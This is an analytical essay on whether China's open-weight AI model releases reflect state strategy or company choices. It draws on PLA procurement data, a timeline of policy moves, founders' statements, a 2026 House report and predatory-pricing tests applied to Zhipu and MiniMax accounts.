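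The 2,090 contracts with a published price came to $535.5 million over two years, an average of about $256,000 each. That is small compared with China's military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year, or the roughly $18 billion a year that Alibaba alone plans to spend on cloud and AI infrastructure. State-owned defence groups won the most valuable contracts, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two were companies that did not describe themselves as state-owned. Of these companies, iFlytek Digital won the most contracts, with 20, including one for speech processing and translation.

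The PLA's requests for bids are more revealing than the prices it pays. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 of them from the same two years. The PLA wanted AI to find American ships and submarines, counter American satellites, help commanders choose targets, generate deepfakes, and recognize people by their faces and gait. These requests support the security explanation. Many are plainly aimed at the United States, but at its armed forces rather than its software companies or office workers.

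Public notices leave out classified contracts, and CSET's award data have a gap in early 2023 and lack a price for more than a quarter of contracts. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems and many for small projects with deadlines of three to six months. The army publishes such requests largely to attract companies that haven't worked for it before, so small experiments and new suppliers probably make up a larger share of the notices than of all its purchases. A military laboratory can also download an open-weight model without signing a contract, so purchase records understate the military value of China's open models. But the army's use of a free model doesn't show that anyone released it to help the army.

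### Reading motives from destinations

Most of the money that researchers have traced went to domestic companies across a wide range of industries, or to chips. Industry and local development account for most of the $184 billion in guidance-fund investment, which supports the growth explanation, while the chip funds are the clearest evidence for the self-reliance explanation. Spending on security is harder to measure. Beraja and colleagues' study of the funds estimates that the government buys $5.6 billion of AI a year for all uses, including policing. The army's published contracts add under $300 million a year, and nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much the classified ones are worth.

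The damage explanation would be supported by state payments that depend on foreign use, such as a subsidy for each American customer, a guarantee against losses on exports, or free computing reserved for users abroad. None of these studies reports such a programme, but this is only moderate evidence against the explanation because the researchers weren't looking for one. The fund data show which companies received state money, but not how much those companies lost on foreign sales. The most useful new evidence would be company accounts that separate domestic from foreign losses, along with the agreements that state investors signed. Whether companies are selling below cost is a separate question.

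A critic might object that sorting money by destination makes little sense for a general-purpose technology. Within two years of its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, for example, a facial recognition company had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly 49 per cent. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the company became three times as likely to start exporting. An official who approved the contract could have wanted all of these results. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus*, add that the state is investor, customer and regulator of the same AI companies, so different officials may be pursuing different aims through a single firm.

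Funding that comes without conditions does little to show whether a state's motives are strategic or commercial. A voucher that covers 30 per cent of the cost of training a language model helps a factory that wants better software, a police force that needs translation and an American programmer who downloads the model for free. The voucher therefore fits several explanations about equally well, whatever its size.

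The conditions and timing of government support can still help distinguish the aims, because some choices make sense for only one of them. Facial recognition has many uses, but an increase in police orders straight after a protest is hard to explain as growth policy. A government that wanted only cheap computing would not limit an electricity discount to data centres with Chinese chips if foreign chips did the job for less. If a voucher paid out only when a company released its model's weights, that would show that officials wanted openness itself. Luong reports that the governments of Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have each put millions into open-source AI, so some officials do want it. These sums are small compared with the hundreds of millions it costs to develop and run a leading model.

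## Who decided to give Chinese models away: the state or the firms?

City governments that fund open-source AI may have started the practice of giving models away, or they may have been paying for something companies were already doing. The order of events can help show which, but it is less helpful after January 2025, when companies and officials were both reacting to DeepSeek's success and to each other.

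### Open source before DeepSeek

Kevin Xu, who used to lead international expansion at the code-sharing site GitHub, writes in the newsletter Interconnected that Chinese businesses turned to open source before the state did. By 2008 Alibaba was Asia's largest database customer, and its bills for IBM servers, Oracle databases and EMC storage were becoming unaffordable. It spent five years replacing them with open-source software and cheap standard machines. Alibaba wanted to save money and serve more shoppers, and it had no objection to using foreign technology. Its replacement database, MySQL, came from Sweden and later belonged to Oracle.

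Huawei gave software away for a different reason. In May 2019 the United States put the company on a trade blacklist, which cut it off from Google's Android ecosystem and from American chips. Huawei had to build substitutes, and it published many of them because new software needs outside developers to catch on. In 2020 it used its phone operating system to help start the OpenAtom Foundation, the first Chinese open-source foundation with government backing.

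Xu concludes that "the bureaucrats followed the code and the community". He dates the government's real embrace of open source to 2021, when an industry ministry plan used the term 27 times and set a target of two or three open-source communities with "global influence" by 2025. The "Made in China 2025" plan, published in 2015, had not mentioned open source.

That account is a little too simple. Xu has worked for and advised Chinese open-source companies, so he sees the story from the developers' side. Luong notes that the Chinese Academy of Sciences ran a state-funded project, Red Flag Linux, in the early 2000s to replace Microsoft Windows, and that the 2017 national AI plan promoted open-source platforms. But none of these policies required anyone to publish a language model. Although they made it politically safer for a company to publish its work, they don't explain why a company would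 give away its best product.

### DeepSeek first, Beijing afterwards

Chinese companies were publishing many models before DeepSeek became famous. Luong cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted 32 Chinese open models by 2022 and 337 by 2025. Open models overtook closed ones in China in 2023. This growth coincided with state funding and policy support, as Luong says, but also with the worldwide boom that followed ChatGPT. The American count rose from 213 to 622 over the same period.

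DeepSeek made its licence terms more generous over time. It had previously written its own licence in the style of Meta's (Wang, Huang and Zhong, 2025, *开源大模型DeepSeek实现三个“首次”*), but it released R1 under the standard MIT licence, which lets anyone use the model commercially without asking permission. In late February it published five more sets of code within a week.

Advice to the government followed quickly. Two articles in the same 2025 issue of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' journal drew lessons from DeepSeek for national policy: *Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development* (Wu, 2025) and *Suggestions on building China's artificial intelligence open source innovation ecosystem* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025). On 1 April, Wang, Huang and Zhong of CCID, a government-linked think tank, urged the government to take advantage of the open-source trend and to help chip, software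 and device companies go abroad together. In June, *China's AI Gambit*, by Liu Shaoshan, called for a shift "from a passive posture to a proactive strategic approach", in which China would export open models and products until its technical standards became the world's default.

Advisers don't usually spend months urging a government to adopt a strategy it is already pursuing. Beijing might have had a secret plan they knew nothing about, but CCID in particular is close to the officials who would have had to carry it out, and it treated DeepSeek's success as an opportunity the government had yet to use.

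Rival companies reacted even faster. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, said that after DeepSeek's breakthrough the company's AI team cancelled its holiday travel and slept at the office until it had a competitive model. Baidu, whose chief executive had publicly doubted the value of open source, also began to release models openly, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. Baidu's reason is hard to determine, since DeepSeek's success and the leadership's approval came within weeks of each other. ByteDance is a clearer case, because it published only selected components and kept its focus on products such as Doubao, its AI app, which passed 100 million daily users in December 2025. If Beijing had ordered companies to open their models, it probably would not have exempted one of the largest.

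In March 2026 the government's annual work report praised Chinese open models and promised to keep supporting open-source communities, but that spring some companies began to keep models closed. In April the Taipei Times (2026) described Alibaba's shift towards closed releases and explained that open models bring prestige but don't cover the cost of training and running AI. Zhipu also kept some models closed. Alibaba's Qwen models were the most popular open family in the world, with more than half of all open-model downloads by the newspaper's account. If the state had been directing a campaign to flood the world with free models, it should have tried to stop Alibaba, its most important participant, from pulling back, and there is no public sign that it did. Some officials may have welcomed the change, since there was concern in Beijing about how much China was giving away.

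In July, while Xi was recommending openness in Shanghai, regulators led by the Commerce Ministry were asking Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download model weights freely, according to a Financial Times report that Kotasthane and colleagues cite. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) describes the same tension between promoting Chinese models abroad and restricting the most advanced ones. Webster points out that China's rules on generative AI commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". Companies therefore release their models with permission that the state can withdraw. In October, Beijing proposed export controls on some AI technologies.

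| Date | What happened | Who moved first |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s | State academy backs Red Flag Linux | State |
| 2008–2013 | Alibaba replaces IBM, Oracle and EMC | Company |
| 2017 | National AI plan promotes open-source platforms | State, in general terms |
| 2019–2020 | Huawei publishes its substitutes for American software | Company, under American pressure |
| 2021 | Industry ministry sets open-source targets | State, after the companies |
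| 2023 | Open Chinese models outnumber closed ones | Companies |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | Company |
| February–August 2025 | Leaders praise AI pioneers; AI Plus instruction backs open source | State, after DeepSeek |
| 2025 | Baidu and Moonshot turn to open releases | Companies, with official approval |
| Spring 2026 | Alibaba and Zhipu keep some models closed | Companies, despite official praise for openness |
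| July 2026 | Xi backs openness; regulators discuss limits on downloads | State, in both directions |
| 2026 | New licences make some large users negotiate | Companies |
| October 2026 | Beijing proposes export controls | State |

For language models, the clearest case of the state moving first is the last one, and it was a move towards restriction.

### What the founders said

In a 2024 interview, before R1 gave Beijing a reason to take credit, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that "open source is more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and that contributing to it earns respect, as quoted by Kotasthane and colleagues. He also thought that keeping a model closed would protect a company only briefly, since even OpenAI couldn't stop others from catching up. Respect is also useful to an AI company in practice, and Luong observes that popular open models have helped new Chinese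 companies attract talent, capital and customers.

Liang's account fits the commercial explanation only loosely. He said that DeepSeek set out to reach the technical frontier and build an ecosystem, not to make a quick profit, and Xu describes the company as having grown out of a hedge fund with no business model. Liang also regretted that Chinese companies had long left innovation to others. That regret is a kind of national pride, but one private businessman's pride doesn't show that the state had a prestige motive when DeepSeek released R1.

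In March 2024, when Moonshot's models were still closed, its founder Yang Zhilin said that publishing a leading model would probably be irrational and that "it's the laggards who might do that", to stir things up. Moonshot later published Kimi K2. When asked in August 2025 whether the reason was belief or market tactics, Yang said it was both. He said that opening the model did not improve it but did help Moonshot find customers, such as a start-up that wants to train a legal assistant on top of K2. His 2024 remark is unusually credible because it makes his later decision look like an admission of weakness.

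Tsai's third reason is that Alibaba sells cloud computing. Free models increase demand for AI, and developers who use them need machines to run them on. At the World Government Summit in 2026, he distinguished companies like Alibaba, which can earn money elsewhere, from companies that only develop models and struggle to profit from giving them away. This explains why Alibaba might give models away, but not why Moonshot would. It also suggests that Alibaba would give away less if cloud sales stopped covering the cost, which may be part of what happened in April.

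The three founders were speaking publicly and had reasons to sound principled or clever. Still, each gives a motive that suits his own company's position, and the companies have behaved differently, roughly as one would expect from those positions. A shared instruction from Beijing would explain their similarities but not these differences.

### Why the lost fees mattered less in China

A company that publishes its weights gives up some of the fees it could have charged, so the decision depends on how large those fees would have been. Chinese customers were already reluctant to pay for software, and they had hundreds of models to choose from. Chinese commentators called the competition among these models the "hundred-model war", and Kotasthane and colleagues argue that the resulting price war made open release the normal way to survive.

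Suppose a start-up could sell 50 million yuan of API access a year with a closed model, but would lose 60 per cent of those sales if it published the weights. Publishing pays if the extra attention brings in more than 30 million yuan of other business. If the closed model could earn 500 million yuan, that attention would have to bring in more than 300 million. A company can therefore have good reasons to publish its weights while it is small and unknown, and to stop once customers are willing to pay.

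Foreign customers are part of that calculation. Xu argues that slow growth at home has pushed Chinese technology companies abroad, where the label "China" puts many buyers off. A free model lets those buyers test the product before trusting the seller. Xu says it is historically inaccurate to see open releases as part of an "evil plan" to flood the world. His history supports him on how the practice began, but it doesn't establish what officials have wanted since they noticed that it worked.

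### Did the chip shortage force companies to open their models?

Shao and Graylin argue that Chinese companies published their models and let others run them because American chip controls made it hard to get enough chips to serve large numbers of customers. If they are right, the United States did more than China to bring about the releases it now objects to.

Kotasthane and colleagues call it a myth that Chinese companies gave their models away because they lacked the chips to serve them. They accept the writer Amit Kumar's distinction between training a model, which takes a fixed number of chips for a few weeks or months, and serving it, which takes computing power that grows with every user. A Chinese company might therefore have enough chips to train a model but too few to serve it. But the researchers give two reasons to doubt that this explains openness. Chinese cloud providers had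 spare capacity for serving models, which older chips can handle well enough. And Alibaba, which had the most computing power in China, published the most models, while start-ups with less often tried to keep theirs closed. Meta also published its models, though it faced no export controls and owned one of the world's largest collections of chips.

The first reason is weak. Their source on overcapacity dates from June 2025, and the half-empty provincial data centres showed that idle chips can coexist with a shortage. They also mention pressure on cloud providers to raise their rates, which one would not expect in a glut, although rising costs might explain it.

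The comparison between companies is better evidence, but it needs more care than it has received. Alibaba publishes models despite having chips, but this may be because its cloud business gives it a reason to publish that most start-ups lack, not because chips don't matter. ByteDance and Baidu are also large companies, but ByteDance published selectively and Baidu came late to openness. Comparing Moonshot at two different times avoids the problem of differences between companies. It faced American chip controls both in March 2024, when Yang defended closed models, and in 2025, when he published K2. DeepSeek's success came in between, so the controls alone can't explain the change.

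The controls may have encouraged openness less directly, by keeping Chinese companies behind. Luong estimates that xAI used about 33 times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. If the shortage of computing power keeps Chinese companies behind, then by Yang's reasoning it makes sense for them to publish their models. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, similarly says that Chinese companies "cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share".

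### Five explanations, two loops and a missing quotation

Kotasthane and colleagues at the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy centre, offer five explanations for China's open models: low training costs, prestige, an attack on American companies' revenue, the state's ability to absorb losses, and demand for Chinese infrastructure. They acknowledge that some of these explanations conflict. If training is cheap, companies don't need the state to absorb their losses, and if the releases come from a chaotic investment boom, they don't come from a conscious strategy for prestige. The attack on American revenue and the infrastructure business fit together well, since they reduce American companies' income and increase China's.

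They reconcile the second conflict by suggesting that Beijing noticed how useful the open models were and amplified a trend it had not started. The sequence of events supports this. They also argue that Beijing could coordinate five companies but not seven hundred, so it can't easily restrict releases until the industry consolidates. By the same argument, Beijing is unlikely to have coordinated the earlier rush to publish.

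In August 2026 they forecast that Beijing would begin gradual restrictions around late 2028, once the domestic market had consolidated, foreign users were locked in and American pricing power had fallen further. But Beijing proposed its controls in October 2026. Officials may care less about keeping foreign users than they assumed, though the proposal could still change before it takes effect.

Luong describes two loops that reinforce each other. In the first, open models attract developers, who adapt and improve them, and the improved models attract more developers. In the second, cheap models spread through Chinese factories, where they produce data companies can use to build better models. At one factory in Guangdong, AI trained on data from high-definition cameras cut equipment repairs by 20 per cent and saved over 1 million yuan a year.

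Both loops are plausible, but they explain less about foreign releases than they seem to. Yang says that opening K2 did not improve the base model, which weakens the first loop, at least for Moonshot. The second loop needs cheap models in Chinese factories, but it would work just as well if nobody outside China could download them, because an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers sends no factory data back to China. It is a good reason for Beijing to want open models at home, and it supports the growth explanation.

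Luong's introduction leaves open whether China chose this approach or was forced into it. Yet Kotasthane and colleagues quote Luong's paper as concluding that the approach is "not a second-best adaptation" to chip controls but "a coherent doctrine". That wording appears in neither the body of the paper nor its appendices. They also attribute the conclusion to the Commission, although the paper carries a disclaimer that its release does not imply the Commission's endorsement.

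Parts of Luong's paper do suggest the stronger reading. One heading calls China's approach "State-Directed Open AI", and the first key finding is that China "has opted to go all in" on open source. Techstrong.it, a trade publication, instead described the strategy as one that Chinese developers were using to stay competitive. Readers of either retelling would not learn that Luong left open whether the strategy came from preference or necessity.

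### How widely the models have spread

A plan to exploit foreign use of Chinese models is more believable as a reason to keep releasing them openly than as a reason to start. At the end of 2024, few people outside China used its open models, so officials had little foreign dependence to exploit. By the time the State Council published its AI Plus instruction in August 2025, Chinese models had just overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

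| Measure | Chinese models | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use on OpenRouter | 1.2 per cent, rising to nearly 30 per cent | Late 2024 to late 2025 |
| Ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face | Seven | November–December 2025 |
| Versions that developers have built from Qwen | Over 100,000, rising to over 200,000 | Late 2025 to mid-2026 |
| Total downloads of Qwen | Over 1 billion | By July 2026 |
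| Share of visits to leading American and Chinese chatbot sites | About 7 per cent | August 2025 |

The last row shows how much the choice of measure matters. Luong cites figures showing that ChatGPT's website had 5.7 billion visits in December 2025, compared with 451 million for DeepSeek's. Chinese companies were doing very well among developers who build with free models, but rather badly among people who just want a chatbot. Stanford HAI adds that nobody knows the full extent of use, because anyone with suitable machines can run an open model without telling its developer. It also found that users liked DeepSeek's models because they were free, adaptable and good enough, though not the best at everything. Users with those reasons would have chosen the models whatever Beijing intended.

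### The House committees' case for a deliberate strategy

On 20 November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the most forceful official argument that the state is behind the releases. The fourth finding of their joint report is that open-weight distribution is "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence", supported by state policy and capital. The select committee's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), goes further and says in its headline that China is trying to get American companies "addicted".

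The inquiry began as a study of security risks, not of Chinese motives. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) described the subject in April as the security risks of growing American use of Chinese models, including models that companies had built through distillation. Over seven months the committees collected documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. They also held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics, received classified briefings, and consulted frontier AI developers and cybersecurity executives.

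These sources convincingly support the committees' view that American companies use Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. But Airbnb can't know why Alibaba published Qwen, or whether an official told it to. The committees' account of their sources names no Chinese developer or official. If the developers the committees consulted were American, they compete with the companies under investigation. The report's classified annex might contain better evidence of intent, but the public can't assess it.

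The public case rests on four kinds of evidence. The first is the State Council's instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", which shows that the central government wants influence. But the phrase is close to the industry ministry's 2021 target of communities with "global influence", so it may reflect a habit of Chinese planning documents more than a response to AI models. Influence can also mean that foreigners respect Chinese software and follow its standards but can still switch away from it.

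The second is more striking. Researchers at a state academy described China's approach as combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", and the committees take this to mean lasting dependence on Chinese technology. That is a fair reading of the words, but the researchers belong to the advisory level of the system, where people suggest strategies as well as describe them, so the phrase may be a recommendation rather than an account of existing policy. Liu was making a similarly ambitious recommendation to Beijing in June 2025, when he compared his plan to America's promotion of the internet's basic protocols. He complained that China still lagged far behind in its open-source community and its influence over standards. In that proposal he wants China to set the rules for other countries' technology, assumes that they will go on using it, and says nothing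 about wrecking their economies.

State funds, shareholders and subsidised computing keep loss-making developers going. This support makes it easier for them to give models away and gives officials a way to apply pressure, but it doesn't show that officials have done so. MERICS found that state support goes mainly to chips and AI frameworks, with much less direct support for models. A shareholder agreement that required a company to publish its weights would be evidence that the state directed the release, but the committees' foreword doesn't mention one.

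The fourth is the new licence terms for large commercial users, which the committees call the start of a "monetization phase". Meta had a similar rule years earlier. Wang, Huang and Zhong note that it required products with more than 700 million monthly users to apply for a licence to use Llama 3. Giving models away and charging later does look like a trap, but hardly anyone took Meta's rule as evidence of an American plan to make the world dependent. A company that wants to reach many small users and charge the few big ones would write the same clause in either country.

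This evidence makes it likely that some Chinese officials would welcome foreign dependence on Chinese models, and fairly likely that this is one reason Beijing has let the releases continue. It is much weaker evidence that Beijing designed the releases. It gives almost no support to the damage explanation, because the committees' own theory is about keeping American customers and charging them later.

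Foreign users may also depend on Chinese models less than the committees fear. The committees are right that a company that has adapted a Chinese model and built it into its products could need months to replace it. But the copy it has downloaded will keep working whatever Beijing does, so a cut-off would only deny it later versions. Kotasthane and colleagues judge that foreign users are not yet locked in. If Beijing was building dependence in order to exploit it, it was premature to discuss limits on foreign downloads in July 2026, because users who fear losing access still have time to leave.

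The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) makes a more careful version of the argument, saying that widespread use of Chinese AI gives the Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". On this account, an American official can worry about dependence without having to prove that anybody planned it, but also can't use the leverage as proof of a plan.

Early reactions to the House report did little to test its claim about intent. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported that none of the three American companies immediately responded to a request for comment. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies supported the report and told Smalley that China's leaders were using state policy and capital to kill competition. His claim is close to version A of the damage explanation and goes beyond the committees'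 finding about dependence. He based it on China having done this in other industries, which makes the claim worth checking but doesn't show that it happened here.

The closest Beijing came to a public answer was ten weeks before the report, when it responded to American accusations of distillation. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who had not read the accusations in detail but attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance and a commitment to open cooperation. Mao was defending the companies, but she was also crediting national policy for their success. Chinese officials like to present DeepSeek and its successors as the result of good planning, and American critics of China have their own reasons to agree. The two governments' agreement that the state was in charge all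 along is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

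## Are the low prices predatory?

Mark Montgomery charges that China's leaders use state capital to kill competition. Courts have handled a similar charge for decades, that a company sells at a loss to drive out its rivals. Judges can rarely establish what a seller was thinking, so they compare its price with its costs and consider whether it could ever have recouped its losses. Trade officials apply a different test to imports that reveals even less about motive.

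### Cost and recoupment

In 1975 the American legal scholars Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner proposed that courts treat a price as predatory if it is below marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. A company that sells below marginal cost loses money on each extra sale, so it must have another reason for selling. Accounts don't record marginal cost, so Areeda and Turner suggested using average variable cost instead, which is the total of the costs that rise with output, divided by output. For an AI company, this is mainly the cost of the chips and electricity used to answer customers' requests. Past research doesn't count, because the company has already paid for it.

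Companies also sell below variable cost for innocent reasons, such as attracting their first customers. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the US Supreme Court therefore required a second element, recoupment. The seller must have a realistic prospect of earning back its losses by later charging more than a competitive price. Brown & Williamson had undercut a rival's generic cigarettes, and there was evidence that it wanted to force the rival's prices up. Wanting to hurt a competitor isn't enough under American law, and the rival lost its case. Brown & Williamson had only about 12 per cent of the market, so it could recoup its losses only if the other big cigarette makers raised their prices too, which the Court thought unlikely.

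European law gives intent a larger role. Since the *AKZO* judgment of 1991, the EU's top court has presumed that a dominant company pricing below average variable cost is trying to eliminate competitors. A price that covers variable cost but not total cost, which includes research, is illegal only if other evidence shows a plan to eliminate competitors. The accuser doesn't have to prove that the company could later recoup its losses.

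### Why anti-dumping law fits badly

Shao and Graylin reject the accusation that China is "dumping" cheap models on the United States to put its labs out of business. In trade law, dumping means exporting a product for less than its normal value, which is usually its price in the exporter's home market. If home sales don't provide a fair comparison, officials can use the price in a third country, or the cost of production plus overheads and profit. The importing country may then impose a duty if the imports injure its industry. It doesn't have to show that the exporter had hostile intent or could recoup its losses, so a company that charges less abroad only because its brand is unknown there can still be dumping.

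The law was written for goods, on which customs officers can collect a duty at the border, but a download doesn't pass through customs. In a related area of trade law, an American appeals court ruled in 2015 that a trade agency's power over imported "articles" did not cover digital models of teeth sent from Pakistan to Texas, because they were not material things.

The price comparison fails too, because a model that anyone can download free has the same price in Shanghai and Chicago. Comparing the price with cost doesn't help much, because the cost per copy depends on how many copies people make. If a model cost $200 million to train, the training cost is $200 a copy for a million downloads and $20 a copy for ten million. A duty set as a percentage of a zero price would raise nothing. And when an American company such as Fireworks runs a Chinese model for American customers, those customers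 are buying an American service.

### Kimi K2.5 as a worked example

According to Luong, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens in January 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability. These are blended prices that assume three input tokens for every output token. The price gap can look much larger when the models aren't matched for ability. Sinolytics, a consultancy, compares a small model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, at $0.28 per million output tokens, with a large one, Claude Opus 4.8, at $25, which is about 89 times as much.

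Neither gap shows that anyone is selling below cost. Whether Moonshot is doing so depends on its own costs, not on OpenAI's price. Suppose that serving a million tokens costs Moonshot $0.80 and that training the model cost $200 million. At a price of $1.20, each million tokens leaves $0.40 towards training, so Moonshot recovers the $200 million after selling 500 trillion tokens. Suppose also that it sells only 400 trillion before a newer model replaces this one. Training then costs $0.50 per million tokens, which brings the full cost to $1.30.

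| Assumed serving cost per million tokens | Left over from $1.20 | Tokens needed to recover training | Does $1.20 cover serving? | Does it cover full cost at 400 trillion tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $0.90 | 222 trillion | Yes | Yes (full cost $0.80) |
| $0.80 | $0.40 | 500 trillion | Yes | No ($1.30) |
| $1.10 | $0.10 | 2,000 trillion | Yes | No ($1.60) |
| $1.50 | –$0.30 | Never | No | No ($2.00) |

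If the serving cost is $0.80, Moonshot passes the Areeda–Turner test but is selling below full cost. A European court would first have to find that Moonshot was dominant, which is hard to imagine, and would then want other evidence of a predatory plan. If the serving cost is $1.50, Moonshot fails every cost test. An accuser who doesn't know the serving cost can't tell which case applies.

Selling 500 trillion tokens is ambitious but possible. In August 2026 Zhipu (Z.ai) tested a new model anonymously on OpenRouter and the coding service OpenCode. The model handled more than 62 trillion tokens in six days, according to Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). At that rate it would reach 500 trillion in about seven weeks. But demand for a new test model may not last, and a developer earns no revenue from tokens that other companies serve using its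 open model.

Lawyers could also disagree about whether to count the cost of training. Areeda and Turner would exclude it as money already spent. But Zhipu released six versions of its GLM model in about 11 months, and training looks more like a running cost for a company that has to keep retraining to stay in business.

Because Kimi K2.5's weights are open, American companies can rent chips and sell access to it without Chinese subsidies. Their prices provide a check on Moonshot's that courts seldom have. If several of them charged around $1.20 month after month, Moonshot's price would probably cover its serving cost, although some of these companies might also be losing money to win customers. If none of them could charge less than $3, Moonshot's price would be suspicious.

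### What two companies earn and lose

Zhipu and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong and publish accounts. Their gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of sales, roughly indicates whether their prices cover variable cost. The adjusted losses below mainly exclude share-based pay and changes in the accounting value of investors' shares.

| Company and period | Revenue | Gross margin | Research spending | Adjusted loss | Loss per unit of revenue |
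|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first half 2025 | $30.4 million | 12.1% | $124.3 million | $138.7 million | 4.6 |
| MiniMax, first half 2026 | $116.6 million | 17.9% | $296.9 million | $293.0 million | 2.5 |
| Zhipu, first half 2025 | 191 million yuan | 50.0% | 1,595 million yuan | 1,752 million yuan | 9.2 |
| Zhipu, first half 2026 | 954 million yuan | 26.4% | 2,131 million yuan | 1,964 million yuan | 2.1 |

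MiniMax's and Zhipu's sales covered their direct costs but fell far short of paying for research. MiniMax would have had to charge about three and a half times as much to break even on the same sales in early 2026, and Zhipu about three times as much.

Low AI prices explain little of the largest headline losses. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows a pre-tax loss of $1.87 billion for 2025, up from $465 million in 2024. But the direct cost of everything MiniMax sold in 2025 was only $59 million, so underpricing couldn't have caused a loss that large. Much of the loss was probably an accounting charge. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows that $254 million of its $402 million loss in the first half of 2025 came from revaluing investors' preferred shares, which rise in value when a company does well.

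Zhipu's overall margin fell because its business changed. It used to earn most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own machines. The brokerage Webull cites prospectus figures that put Zhipu's gross margin between 54.6 and 64.6 per cent from 2022 to 2024. API access, which competes directly with OpenAI, then grew from 15 to 87 per cent of revenue. 李 (2026) reports in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%* that the gross margin on API access rose from –0.4 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 24.6 per cent a year later. Zhipu was therefore selling API access slightly below direct cost in early 2025, with a shortfall of about 116,000 yuan (roughly $16,000) on sales of 29.1 million yuan.

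Zhipu has also raised prices. By the end of August its average API price had roughly doubled since the start of the year, while the number of tokens it served had grown more than fortyfold. It also reports that the cost of serving a token fell by 80 per cent. Together, these price and cost changes would have raised its API margin from the 18.9 per cent it reports for 2025 to above 90 per cent, but it earned only 24.6 per cent. Most of the improvement may have come late in the period, or the price and cost figures may cover different mixes of models. Either way, a company trying to deprive American labs of revenue would be unlikely to double its prices while those labs were still growing.

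MiniMax's accounts are less encouraging. The company reports that its margin rose from 12.1 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 17.9 per cent in the first half of 2026. But subtracting its first-half figures from its full-year figures for 2025 gives a margin of about 34 per cent for the second half. The margin then nearly halved over the next six months, as MiniMax sold more to businesses and developers. Price cuts may explain part of the fall, but the accounts don't separate their effect from that of the change in what it sold.

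Averages can also hide losses on particular products or customers. MiniMax earned 60.8 per cent of its early 2026 revenue outside mainland China, but it doesn't report costs by region, so profits elsewhere could be hiding losses on its American sales. Companies may record the cost of free use as marketing or research, which raises the reported gross margin. Still, MiniMax's revenue grew more than fivefold at home and only a little over threefold abroad, which isn't what one would expect if foreign markets were the main target.

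American labs have lost far more money. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $7.8 billion on revenue of $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025, according to The Information, a technology news site. It lost about $1.80 for every dollar of revenue, which was less than MiniMax or Zhipu lost per dollar at the time but close to Zhipu's ratio a year later. Heavy losses alone don't prove predatory intent, since OpenAI has them too.

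It also matters who pays for the losses. Zhipu raised about HK$31.4 billion (roughly $4 billion) by selling shares in July 2026. That was more than three times what it had raised before listing, when its backers included state-owned investors. J.P. Morgan analysts expect it to make an adjusted profit by 2028 (Mo and Baptista, 2026, *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*), and investors who expect a profit have an ordinary reason to fund losses. Direct government grants seem to matter little at MiniMax. Companies usually report such grants under other income, and all of MiniMax's other income was $8.0 million in early 2026, less than 3 per cent of its adjusted loss. But the state could also help by subsidizing cloud providers, which would show up only as lower bills.

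### Can anyone recoup the cost of a free model?

A company that has published a model's weights can't easily raise the price of that model later. If Moonshot raised the price of Kimi K2.5 to $5, other hosts could keep selling it near cost. Each free release also limits what anyone can charge for later models, since customers can go on using the old one if the new one isn't worth the extra money.

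A developer can still earn money by closing its later models or changing their licences, as some Chinese companies have done. Closing a model earns money only if customers need the newest one, and American labs would compete for those customers. To charge a monopoly price, Moonshot would need Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Zhipu to fail or to raise their prices too, much as Brown & Williamson needed the other cigarette makers to raise theirs. Beijing might be able to make Chinese companies raise prices together, but it can't make Google do so.

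Even then, recoupment could take a long time. Suppose a company loses $3 billion driving out its rivals, and can then charge $0.40 per million tokens above the competitive price on 500 trillion tokens a year. It would earn an extra $200 million a year and need 15 years to recover the loss. With ten times the volume it would need only 18 months, but such a large market would also attract new competitors.

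Selling related services is a more realistic way to make money. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* describes Chinese models as loss leaders for their parent companies' cloud platforms. This fits Alibaba, but Zhipu has no parent cloud business and instead sells access to models it also releases for free. In *Launch of GLM-5.2* (published under its legal name at the time, Knowledge Atlas Technology), Zhipu told investors that it expected the openly licensed model to increase paid API use. Neither business model requires American labs to fail first. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes the long-term viability of these strategies as uncertain, so investors may lose their money, but that risk doesn't make the low prices predatory.

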